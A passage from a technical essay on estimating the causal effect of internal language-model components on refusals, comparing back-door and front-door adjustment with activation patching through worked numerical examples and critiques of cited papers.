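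Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, study causal graphs in which some variables are functions of their parents. In one of their examples, a cause and an outcome have a recorded common cause. The effect is not identifiable without a positivity condition. It is identifiable if every value of the cause is possible at every value of the common cause, but a cause that is a function of the common cause can't meet that condition. According to *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022), Shpitser and Pearl showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each value of the cause is possible given the cause's recorded parents. A component whose inputs are recorded doesn't meet this condition either, because its inputs determine its value.

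A second model with the same records as the one in the numerical example confirms the failure. Suppose that its component has no influence on the answer, and some other part of the network responds to alarming words:

P(refuse) = 0.1 + 0.7 × harmful + 0.1 × alarming.

The component is on for exactly the alarming prompts, so the two models refuse every prompt with the same probability. No log of prompts, activations and answers, however long, can distinguish them. Yet forcing the component on instead of off changes the refusal rate by 0.10 in the original model and has no effect on it in the other. The earlier result of 0.10 was correct only because the example was defined so that wording affects the answer through the component alone.

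Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. Stochastic positivity fails when a sample happens to contain no treated people in some group, which a larger sample may fix. More data cannot fix a deterministic failure, because people in the group could never receive the treatment. Positivity fails deterministically for a component. Such a failure can make the causal question itself doubtful in other fields, where, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) remarks, asking what would have happened without a treatment may not be meaningful if someone is certain to receive it. The question is meaningful for a component because a researcher can overwrite its activation and observe the result.

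Interpretability papers sometimes give another reason for distrusting recorded activations. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for attention heads that make medical image question-answering models rely on a misleading sentence over a scan. They argue that ranking heads by their activations confuses causation with correlation, because there are back-door paths through an unobserved variable, which stands for such things as overlapping words and ambiguous images. They therefore intervene on the heads. But overlapping words and ambiguity are properties of the inputs, which the researchers have in full. These properties may be hard to name and measure separately, but adjusting for the entire input would block every back-door path through them. The lack of positivity prevents that adjustment, and would do so even if someone measured every one of these properties perfectly.

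Determinism can sometimes help with identification. Chen and Darwiche's main result is that some effects become identifiable when hidden variables elsewhere in the graph are known to be functions of their parents. For instance, the prompt determines every activation upstream of a component, so holding the prompt fixed also holds those activations fixed, even if they weren't recorded. The difficulty is that the prompt also determines the cause under study.

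### Adjusting for part of the prompt

A researcher might adjust for only some features of the prompt, such as its topic, its length and a few dozen directions in the residual stream. The component's activation may then vary among prompts that share those features, but perhaps only slightly. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that each added variable makes it more plausible that the analyst has captured all the confounding, but also brings the variables closer to perfectly predicting the cause, which here is the component's activation.

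Many estimation methods require *strict overlap*, meaning the propensity score stays between some constant η and 1 − η in every group. D'Amour and colleagues prove that no classifier can then predict the cause from the adjustment variables with an accuracy above 1 − η. Researchers can therefore check overlap with a classifier that predicts from the chosen features whether the component is on. If it is right 99% of the time, η is at most 0.01. In a group of 1,000 prompts where the component is on for 1%, the refusal rate with the component on is estimated from only ten prompts. The residual stream has thousands of entries and the component's output is a function of them, so adjusting for more entries steadily reduces overlap.

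Coarse labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" avoid the problem because both groups contain many prompts with the component on and many with it off. But a back-door path stays open to the extent that the label misses relevant differences between prompts, so even a fairly accurate label can leave much of the confounding in place.

Suppose that a judge mislabels a random 10% of each kind of prompt in the numerical example. It labels 500 prompts as harmful:

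| Prompts labelled harmful | Number | A | Expected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 360 | 1 | 324 |
| Harmless, alarming | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful, plain | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Harmless, plain | 40 | 0 | 4 |

Among the 500 prompts labelled harmful, the model refuses 326 of 370 (0.881) with the component on and 76 of 130 (0.585) with it off, a difference of 0.296. Among the 500 labelled harmless, it refuses 54 of 130 (0.415) with the component on and 44 of 370 (0.119) with it off, again a difference of 0.296. The adjusted estimate is therefore about 0.30, three times the true effect.

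The label is right 90% of the time but removes only about half of the confounding. Among prompts labelled harmful, 97% of those that turn the component on are actually harmful, compared with 69% of those that don't, so harmfulness is still correlated with the component's state within the group. The estimate would be 0.21 with a label that was right 95% of the time, and 0.13 with one that was right 99% of the time.

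If the researcher knows the judge's error rate and knows that the errors are random, algebra can correct for them. Let h be the number of truly harmful prompts among the 500 that turn the component on. The judge labels 370 of these 500 as harmful, so 0.9h + 0.1(500 − h) = 370, which gives h = 400. The same method recovers the refusal counts, which then give the correct effect.

A real judge's errors are unlikely to be random, however. It might be misled by the same alarming words that the component responds to. Suppose it labels half of the plainly worded harmful prompts as harmless and half of the alarmingly worded harmless prompts as harmful, and gets all the others right. It is as accurate as before, mislabelling 100 of the 1,000 prompts. Among those labelled harmful, the model refuses 370 of 450 with the component on (0.822) and 40 of 50 with it off (0.800). The difference is 0.02, as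 it is among those labelled harmless. Adjusting for these labels therefore turns a large overestimate into an estimate close to zero.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, offer a way to think about such results. They study how a property of a text, such as its sentiment, affects readers, and measure how often the best possible guess of that property from the adjustment variables would be wrong. A higher error than the true confounders would give means that the variables miss some confounding. A lower error means that they contain information about the cause beyond what confounding explains. As the error approaches zero, so does the share of texts that allow a fair comparison. The same measure can be worked out for the component:

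| Adjusting for | Error in guessing A | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.52 |
| True harmfulness | 20% | 0.10 |
| Label with random errors | 26% | 0.30 |
| Label misled by wording | 10% | 0.02 |
| Whole prompt | 0% | Undefined |

The label with random errors contains too little information about harmfulness, and the other label partly reflects the wording. The 20% benchmark requires knowing the true confounders. A researcher studying a real model would see both labels' error rates and estimates but wouldn't know which estimate to trust.

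### An assumption that would make adjustment work

Adjustment would succeed if the bypass affected the answer only through some summary of the prompt, and the component's activation still varied among prompts with the same summary. In the numerical example, harmfulness is such a summary. Researchers who study how texts affect readers face the same problem and have developed methods based on this idea.

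Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. The email's topic could be a confounder, but adjusting for the whole text makes the propensity score 0 or 1, because the text determines whether the email is polite. They instead train a model to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for these two predictions. This excludes anything in the text that reveals its politeness but has no other bearing on the outcome.

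In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) apply a similar idea to a language model's internal activations. They use the model to write biographies of political candidates and estimate how a military background affects voters' ratings. They warn against adjusting for the activations directly, since these determine whether the biography mentions military service. Instead they learn a much smaller summary of them, which they call a deconfounder. Their key assumption, separability, is that the candidate's military background can be changed without changing the other features that matter to voters.

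The two methods train the summary differently. Gui and Veitch also train their network to predict the treatment, so that it keeps information about confounders. Imai and Nakamura object that a summary trained this way retains everything that predicts the treatment, which brings back propensity scores of 0 and 1. The objection applies less to Gui and Veitch's last step, where they adjust only for the two predicted outcomes.

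Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that define the treatment before learning the summary. They advise against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, since confounders predict it too. In the numerical example, the researcher would delete the alarming words from each prompt and estimate harmfulness from the rest. This could work well, but only if the researcher already knew what the component responds to.

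All of these methods need an assumption that is much harder to defend for a component than for an email. Given the records in the numerical example, Gui and Veitch's procedure would predict that the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.8 when the component is off and 0.9 when it is on. For a harmless prompt, the predictions would be 0.1 and 0.2. Grouping prompts by these pairs of predictions is the same as grouping them by harmfulness, so the estimated effect would be 0.10. But the records include no harmful, alarmingly worded prompts with the component off, so the 0.8 for those prompts comes from plainly worded harmful ones. If the wording affected the answer through another part of the network instead of through the component, the records, predictions and estimate would all be the same, but the true effect would be zero.

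In a network like this, any component's activation varies only with the prompt. If it differs among prompts with the same summary, some other feature of those prompts must cause the difference, and the adjustment requires that this feature affect the answer only through the component. Nearly the whole network bypasses a single attention head, so for a head this means that no other head or MLP may pass on the same feature in a way that affects refusal. Researchers could test this by changing the wording while holding the component's activation fixed, but they could then also measure the component's effect by activation patching and would no longer need the adjustment. The formula becomes useful again when researchers choose the prompts that supply the replacement activations.

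### Sampled tokens and injected noise

Random token sampling does not help with an activation recorded at the end of the prompt, because the model computes that activation before it samples any tokens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) records activations at this point partly to keep generated tokens from contaminating them.

Activations during the reply do vary between runs of the same prompt, because the model samples different tokens, but those tokens also affect the rest of the reply by other routes. Suppose a component turns on whenever the reply begins with "Sorry". It will be on in most runs that end in refusal and off in most others, even if overwriting it would change nothing. Adjusting for the tokens sampled so far would block this path, but the prompt and those tokens together determine the activation, so positivity fails again. Similarly,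 Imai and Nakamura require the language model in their own design to choose its tokens deterministically, because random choices could confound the treatment in unknown ways.

Noise that a researcher injects can be more useful, depending on where it enters the network. If the researcher adds independent random noise to the component's output, its activation varies when the prompt is fixed, so positivity can hold even when adjusting for the whole prompt. But this is already a randomised experiment, so the adjustment is no longer needed to remove confounding. In the numerical example, the researcher could toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to force the component on or off. Adjusting for harmfulness would then only make the estimate more precise, reducing its standard error from about 0.031 to 0.022 with 1,000 prompts.

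Noise injected further upstream, for example into the embeddings, changes both the component and its bypass, so it is a confounder. If the researcher records the noise and adjusts for it along with the prompt, the activation is again fully determined by the two. The size of the noise also matters, because small disturbances to a component that normally outputs 0 or 1 show how the answer responds to values near 0 and near 1, but not what would happen if a 0 became a 1.

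### Equally accurate probes with different effects

Without a valid adjustment, a strong association may not reflect a strong effect. Kazei's study, published in November 2026, shows how much the two can differ. It examined refusals to answer factual questions. Kazei asked the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147, usually with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei did not test whether the same directions are involved in refusing harmful requests.

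Kazei trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The questions were a likely source of confounding, because every question the model refused was about something after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Kazei therefore also compared refusals only with wrong answers to questions about things after the cutoff, which is a coarse adjustment for one feature of the prompt. Within this group, the probe was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question and its category, so the activations contained information that those classifiers did not extract.

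Kazei compared a probe trained on the model's final activations after the model had rescaled them with one trained on the same activations before rescaling. The probes were almost equally accurate, at 89.4% and 88.9%. Each probe defines a direction in the activations. Kazei added each direction to the model's activations on questions the model had answered wrongly, scaling both vectors to about 90% of the activations' length. The direction from the rescaled activations changed the first token to a typical refusal opening on 92% of the questions, compared with 41% for the other direction.

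Even the 41% may overstate the weaker direction's specific effect. In a separate test on 30 questions, control directions (random or from a probe trained on shuffled labels) produced refusal openings up to 40% of the time at comparable or smaller sizes. The weaker probe could therefore predict refusals very well even though its direction had little more effect than an arbitrary one.

These figures concern the first token, and the effect on whole replies was much smaller. When Kazei added the stronger direction on 30 wrongly answered questions, 97% of the replies began like refusals, but the judge counted only 30% as refusals. The other replies typically began with "As of 2024" and then answered the question. Forcing the reply to start with "As", without changing the activations, produced refusals on 37% of the same questions.

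## Using a mediator when the confounder is treated as unobserved

Back-door adjustment requires data on the confounders. Pearl proposed the front-door adjustment for cases where the analyst lacks such data but can measure a mediator between the cause and the outcome. For refusals, this seems to avoid the need to label prompts for harmfulness. A researcher would record one component, a second component later in the network and the model's answer, and treat the prompt as unobserved.

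### The conditions and the formula

The standard graph for the method is

A → M → Y

A ← U → Y

where A is the cause, M the mediator, Y the outcome and U an unobserved confounder. M satisfies the *front-door criterion* if

1. M intercepts every directed path from A to Y (a path whose arrows all point towards Y),
2. there is no unblocked back-door path from A to M, and
3. A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

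Pearl's 1995 paper leaves the word "unblocked" out of the front-door criterion. Read literally, that version would exclude the standard graph, because the path A ← U → Y ← M starts with an arrow into A. But the path is blocked, because Y is a collider on it. Later statements of the criterion therefore include the word, such as the one that *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria* (Javidian and Valtorta, 2018) takes from Pearl's book *Causality*.

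The formula comes from using the back-door adjustment twice. Nothing confounds A and M, so the effect of A on M is just the observed association:

P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a).

M and Y are confounded through M ← A ← U → Y, but A lies on this path and the analyst has measured it. Adjusting for A gives

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) P(a′).

A affects Y only by changing M, so the two effects can be chained. Setting A to a produces each value m with probability P(m | do(a)), and each m then produces y with probability P(y | do(m)). Therefore

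P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) P(a′).

Here a is the value being set, and a′ runs over all values of A. U does not appear in the formula. The theorem also needs a form of positivity, meaning that every combination of a and m must sometimes occur. For continuous variables such as activations, Pearl adds that if the relationships are linear with normally distributed errors, the effect is the regression slope of M on A multiplied by the slope of Y on M with A held fixed.

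### Smoking, tar and cancer

*The Effects of Interventions* illustrates the formula with the old dispute over smoking. The tobacco industry suggested that some genotype might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Nobody had measured such a genotype, but suppose that researchers can measure tar in the lungs. The chapter invents a study of 800,000 people at high risk of cancer:

| Group | Number | Lung cancer |
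|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 380,000 | 15% |
| Smokers without tar | 20,000 | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 20,000 | 95% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 380,000 | 90% |

These figures are deliberately unrealistic. Only 14.75% of smokers have cancer, compared with 90.25% of non-smokers, so the tobacco industry could argue that smoking protects against cancer. Its opponents could reply that 95% of smokers have tar deposits, compared with 5% of non-smokers, and that in both groups the cancer rate is five percentage points higher among people with deposits than among those without.

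The graph settles the argument in favour of the opponents. Half of the people smoke, so

P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.55

P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.50.

Combining these with the probability of tar gives

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475

P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025.

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points, although the raw difference is 75.5 points in the other direction.

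*Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023) notes that the front-door formula is a weighted average, which helps to explain how this is possible. For smoking, the formula averages the smokers' actual cancer rate, 0.1475, and the rate non-smokers would have if tar were as common among them as among smokers, which is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.9475. The two rates have equal weight, so the result is 0.5475. The correction depends on the difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar, which reflects the genotype.

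The result also depends on the arrows missing from the graph. If smoking damaged the lungs in some way that didn't involve tar, the first condition would fail. If the other two conditions still held, the formula would then give only the part of the effect that passes through tar, as *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (2017) explains. If the genotype also made people's lungs retain more tar, the other two conditions would fail too.

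### A later component as the mediator

All three front-door conditions generally fail when A is a component and M is a component in a later layer. The residual stream carries A's output past M to other heads and MLPs, so M does not intercept every path. The prompt X also reaches M without going through A, which opens the back-door path A ← X → M. The arrow X → M also opens M ← X → B → Y, where B is the bypass around M, and holding A fixed does not block this path.

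The researcher could instead take the entire residual stream after some later layer, at every token position, as the mediator. If the score depends only on the first token of the answer, this fixes the first fault, because the rest of the network computes that token's logits from those vectors alone. (Later tokens are less simple, since attention heads can also use what earlier layers computed for the prompt.) This mediator also blocks the routes from the prompt to the answer that would otherwise bypass it. But the second condition still fails, because the prompt affects the stream in many ways that do not involve A.

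Positivity fails too, since a particular state of the whole stream will normally occur with only one prompt and so with one value of A. Suppose we ignore this. Once the stream is known, A tells us nothing more about the answer, so P(y | a′, m) is the same as P(y | m), and the formula reduces to

Σ_m P(m | a) P(y | m) = P(y | a).

This is the raw association. In the smoking example, smokers and non-smokers with equal tar still had different cancer rates, and the formula used that difference to correct for the genotype. When the mediator carries the whole association between cause and outcome, no such difference remains, so the adjustment changes nothing.

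The formula can be correct even when a set of variables fails the criterion. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) contains a graph where this happens, so a numerical example is worth working through.

Take the same 1,000 prompts as before, with component A again on for exactly the alarmingly worded ones, but give the network a different later part:

P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.6 × harmful

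P(refuse) = 0.1 + 0.8M

The probability in the first line represents details of the prompt that are unrelated to its wording or harmfulness but help determine whether M turns on. M carries the whole effect of A, and nothing else affects the answer, so the first and third conditions hold. The second fails because harmfulness affects M and tends to accompany A.

| Prompts | Number | A | M on | Expected refusals |
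|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 400 | 1 | 360 | 328 |
| Harmful, plain | 100 | 0 | 70 | 66 |
| Harmless, alarming | 100 | 1 | 30 | 34 |
| Harmless, plain | 400 | 0 | 40 | 72 |

M is on for 390 of the 500 prompts with A on (0.78) and for 110 of the 500 with A off (0.22). The refusal rate is 0.9 when M is on and 0.1 when it is off, whatever the value of A. The front-door formula gives

P(refuse | do(A = 1)) = 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.724

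P(refuse | do(A = 0)) = 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.276

and the difference is 0.448. The raw difference is also 0.448, since the model refuses 362 of the 500 prompts with A on and 138 of the 500 with A off.

The true effect is the difference in refusal rate between forcing A on and forcing it off for all the prompts. With A forced on, M is on for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of them, and the refusal rate is 0.58. With A forced off, M is on for 40% and the refusal rate is 0.42. The true effect is 0.16, so the front-door estimate is 2.8 times too large. Comparing prompts of equal harmfulness would have given the right answer, because the difference is 0.82 − 0.66 = 0.16 among harmful prompts and 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16 among harmless ones.

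No other formula could identify the effect of A on Y from data on A, M and Y alone. Pearl states that an effect is not identifiable if an unobserved variable confounds the cause with a variable it directly affects on the way to the outcome, and here harmfulness confounds A with M. Harmfulness is unobserved only because the researcher chose to ignore the prompts. The front-door adjustment was meant for confounders like the genotype, which nobody could measure. Here the researcher has the full prompts, and leaving them out of the data does not remove the arrows from them to the mediator.

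### A property of the prompt as the cause

The researcher might instead treat a property of the prompt, such as harmfulness, as the cause and the component as the mediator. Positivity is then easier to satisfy, because the component can be on for some harmful prompts and off for others. The other front-door conditions are no easier to satisfy, because harmfulness can affect the answer through paths that bypass the component, and other properties of the prompt can affect both the component and the answer.

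In the original network from the earlier sections, P(refuse) = 0.1 + 0.7 × harmful + 0.1 × A, and component A is on for 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. With harmfulness held fixed, the refusal rate is 0.10 higher when A is on. The front-door estimate of the effect of harmfulness is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.10 = 0.06.

In fact, making a request harmful without changing its wording raises the probability of refusal by 0.7. The formula leaves out this effect because harmfulness acts entirely through the bypass. The effect through the component is zero, since the component responds only to wording. The formula gives 0.06 because people who write harmful prompts tend to use alarming words, so there is a back-door path from harmfulness to the component.

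In the earlier alternative network, the component does nothing and some other part responds to alarming words. This network produces the same records and therefore the same estimate of 0.06. The third condition also fails in this network, because wording affects both the component and the answer by separate routes.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

Researchers have also applied the front-door formula to the text that language models write. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the cause, the chain of thought as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. The unobserved confounder is bias that the model acquired in training. *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same graph to reduce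 stereotyped answers.

In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the model writes 40 chains of thought for a question. A clustering algorithm sorts them into eight groups, and the researchers take the most central chain, r, from each. The group's share of the 40 chains estimates P(r | do(prompt)). To estimate P(answer | do(r)), the researchers show the model the question, r and some similar training examples, each with a faulty chain and a corrected one. They collect ten answers for each r, and a weighted vote over all 80 decides the result.

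The second front-door condition requires that training bias not affect the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues leave out the arrow from training bias to reasoning "to simplify", arguing that models often reason correctly and go wrong only in the last step. In an appendix they accept that the arrow may exist, and that other confounders may affect the reasoning too. Yang and colleagues also omit the arrow, but their examples suggest that it belongs in the graph. One example is a question about which of two receptionists, one Jewish and one Black, stole some merchandise, with no evidence given against either. Some of the model's chains of thought cite racist stereotypes and conclude that the Black receptionist did it.

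The first condition, that the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning, is also doubtful. The prompt is still in the model's input when the model writes the answer, so attention heads can read it directly. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a model's answer does not always follow from its chain of thought.

A more basic problem is that there may be nothing to adjust for. Training bias and safety training are the same for every prompt given to a single model, so neither can confound the relationship between prompt and answer. Yang and colleagues note that supplying a prompt can be viewed as fixing the query's value. If so, running the model on a prompt already carries out do(prompt), and the proportion of runs that give each answer directly estimates P(answer | do(prompt)).

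In one of the paper's worked cases, the question is whether a retiree or a high-school student is the risk-taker, and the text does not contain the answer. In ten ordinary runs, the model answered "the student" six times, "can't answer" three times and "the retiree" once. The second stage raised the estimated probability of "can't answer", which is correct, to 0.8 and lowered that of the student to 0.2. This improves the answer to the question, but it is a worse estimate of how the prompt affects this model's answers than the original ten runs, even though that sample is small.

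The same case casts doubt on the estimate of P(answer | do(r)). One of the three representative chains ended with the conclusion that the retiree was the risk-taker, yet all five answers generated from it were "can't answer", so the model had evidently not followed the chain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can only use examples to guide the model and cannot force it to follow a chain.

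Both methods do well on their benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' method had the highest score in every comparison in their main results, which covered three models and seven datasets. With Llama 3, it answered 87.95% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 82.41% for a majority vote over sampled chains of thought. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about age stereotypes rose from 50.5% with majority voting to 99.0% with their method. But on questions about sexual orientation, Qwen-3 scored 88.8% with their method and 91.9% with a plain prompt.

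These scores are good evidence that the procedures help models answer correctly, but a procedure can do that without satisfying any of the front-door conditions, which require certain arrows to be missing from the graph. The corrected examples are an obvious alternative explanation for the gains. When Zhang and colleagues applied their adjustment to every question in the language-understanding tests, performance fell markedly. They attribute the drop to the examples, because the faulty and corrected chains usually reach opposite answers, which sometimes led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. For their main results, they therefore applied the adjustment only when the sampled answers disagreed enough, using whichever threshold worked best for each model and dataset. Their method also did better when the methods compared used the same amount of computation, which makes extra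 sampling a less likely explanation but does not rule out the examples.

Yang and colleagues' tests of individual parts of the method support the same conclusion. The inner sum of the front-door formula weights prompts by how common they are, so randomly chosen examples should approximate it better than examples chosen for similarity to the case at hand. Yet random examples lowered a combined score for fairness and language quality from 86 to 80 on one half of a stereotype benchmark and from 92 to 86 on the other. Majority voting had scored 80 and 65 with Qwen-3, the model whose scores match those of the full method in this test, so on the first half the method's whole advantage over voting depended on choosing similar examples.

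Two related papers propose methods meant to weaken the assumptions. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a *conditional* front-door adjustment because background documents supplied with a question may influence both the query and the reasoning. This adjustment allows such confounding if the analyst has measured its source. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches between the standard and conditional versions by task type, because the assumptions may not hold for every task.

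Both papers then treat the query q as a constant and drop the sum over queries, which removes the front-door correction. For a question without background documents, Li and colleagues are left with

Σ_r P(r | q) P(y | r, q) = P(y | q),

the ordinary probability of the answer given the query. With documents e, the expression in both papers becomes Σ_e P(y | q, e) P(e), a back-door adjustment for the documents in which the reasoning plays no part.

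The conditional version would give the correct 0.16 in the example with M if the researcher used harmfulness as the measured confounder. But the simple back-door adjustment for harmfulness also gives 0.16, and it doesn't need M. Yang and colleagues' results are not direct evidence about refusals, because every test prompt instructed the model never to refuse.

### A network in which the adjustment would work

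It is possible to construct a network that satisfies the front-door conditions. Keep the same 1,000 prompts and the same component A, and let

P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.8A

P(refuse) = 0.1 + 0.5 × harmful + 0.2M.

The raw refusal rates are 0.68 with A on and 0.22 with A off, a difference of 0.46. M is on for 90% of the prompts with A on and 10% of those with A off, a difference of 0.8. Among prompts with the same value of A, the refusal rate is 0.2 higher when M is on. The front-door estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is correct and requires no harmfulness labels.

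For a real model to behave like this, all of A's influence on the answer would have to pass through M. Harmfulness, and anything else that tends to accompany A, would have to affect M only through A. M would also have to vary among prompts with the same value of A, or positivity would fail. A network's internal computation is deterministic, so this variation would have to come from some feature of the prompt that is unrelated to A and affects the answer only through M. Nothing in the design of a transformer makes these conditions likely to hold.

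Pearl warns that observational data usually cannot test the assumptions in a causal graph. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, note that researchers often consider the front-door assumptions implausible, and show that data can test them under mild conditions if an auxiliary variable is available. Researchers can test the assumptions more directly in a language model. If changing A while holding M fixed changes the answer, the first condition fails. If making a prompt harmful while holding A fixed changes M, and harmfulness tends to accompany A, the second fails. Both tests involve overwriting activations, and a researcher who can do that does not need the front-door formula.

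## Replacing activations directly

A researcher who can overwrite a component's output during a run can measure its effect on refusals without either adjustment. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains activation patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

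### The procedure

For refusals, a patching experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a *donor prompt* and record the component's activation at a chosen token position.
2. Run the model on a *recipient prompt*. When the computation reaches the component, replace its output with the recorded activation. The bypass runs as usual, and later layers work with the mixture.
3. Score the answer, for example with a judge model or with G, the log ratio of refusing to complying first tokens.
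4. Run the same recipient with a comparison activation, which can be its own or a second donor's, and subtract the scores.
5. Average the differences over all the pairs.

In the running example, the component is on (A = 1) for alarmingly worded prompts, and the probability of a refusal is 0.1 + 0.7 × harmful + 0.1 × A. The researcher needs one alarming donor, which supplies the value 1, and one plain donor, which supplies 0. All 1,000 prompts serve as recipients for both. The last three columns give the expected refusals:

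| Recipient prompts | Number | Own activation | A set to 1 | A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 400 | 360 | 360 | 320 |
| Harmful, plain | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless, alarming | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless, plain | 400 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 550 | 450 |

The refusal rates are 0.55 and 0.45, and their difference, 0.10, equals the true effect. The researcher needs only the bottom row, so the prompts don't have to be labeled for harmfulness. With one reply per prompt at each value, sampling tokens at random gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.016. A score computed from the logits doesn't have this error.

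Patching also lets a researcher distinguish models that produce identical logs. In the alternative network with the same records, the component has no effect on refusal, and another part responds to alarming words. The model therefore refuses 500 prompts whichever value the researcher inserts, so the estimated effect is zero. In the network where a later component M carried the whole effect, the front-door formula gave 0.448. Patching A gives the correct 0.16, and the researcher doesn't have to record M.

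### What the replacement identifies

Overwriting the activation carries out do(A = a). It replaces the output that the component would normally compute from the recipient prompt with a constant. This removes the arrow from the prompt to the component, and with it the path A ← X → B → Y that confounded the recorded data. Positivity holds because the researcher runs every recipient prompt with both values of A.

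Confounding can return if the choice of donor depends on the recipient. Suppose a researcher puts alarming donors only into harmful recipients and plain donors only into harmless ones, then compares the two groups. The refusal rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and the difference of 0.8 is mostly due to the recipients' harmfulness. Comparing each recipient with itself avoids this confounding.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account that covers patching and many related methods. They treat a neural network as a causal model, in which a mechanism computes each variable's value, and call Pearl's do(A = a) a *hard intervention*. An *interchange intervention* is a hard intervention that sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. In the earlier notation, where Y(x, A(x′)) is the outcome on x with the activation from x′, their definitions for a change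 from x to x′ are

total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x′, A(x)) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x, A(x′)) − Y(x).

If x is harmless and plainly worded and x′ is harmful and alarming, these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in the running example. This indirect effect comes from putting the refused prompt's activation into the run on the answered prompt. The definition used earlier, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, puts the answered prompt's activation into the run on the refused prompt. Both definitions give 0.1 here, but they can differ when the component's effect depends on what the bypass carries.

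Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory, so Y has to be something that the prompt and the replacement fix completely, such as G or the probability of a refusal. For recipients x₁ to xₙ and two values a and a′, the experiment identifies

(1/n) Σᵢ [Y(xᵢ, a) − Y(xᵢ, a′)].

This is the effect of putting those values in that component at that position, measured on those recipients with that score. The effect could differ for other recipients. The formula also doesn't specify what the activation represents.

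A claim about what part of a network represents needs a further comparison, which Geiger and colleagues call causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether corresponding interventions on both give the same outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the outputs match.

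One candidate algorithm is "work out if the prompt is harmful, and refuse if it is", with its intermediate variable matched to component A. If a refusal probability above 0.5 counts as refusing, this algorithm predicts the running example's behaviour on all 1,000 prompts. When A's activations are swapped between randomly chosen prompts, the algorithm predicts that the answer will follow the donor's harmfulness, but the network's answer always follows the recipient's. The two agree only when donor and recipient are both harmful or both harmless, which is true of half the pairs, so the algorithm's accuracy drops from 100% on ordinary prompts to 50% under intervention. The theory rules out the match even before this test, because A = 1 occurs on both harmful and harmless prompts and so cannot stand for a single value of "harmful".

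### Choosing the component

Some patches have a large effect in any transformer. If a researcher replaces the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position, the later layers compute the first token from the donor's activations alone, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. Replacing the stream at only the final position after the last layer gives the same result, because the logits for the first token depend on nothing else. Any graph of these effects by layer must therefore end at 100% of the total effect, even if the first few layers determined whether the model would refuse.

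This complicates one result in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, which compares ways of training models to refuse. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with each of three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that come with reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they put activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. The score L was the difference in logits between the likeliest refusing token and the likeliest complying token, and they reported

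Δ = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful).

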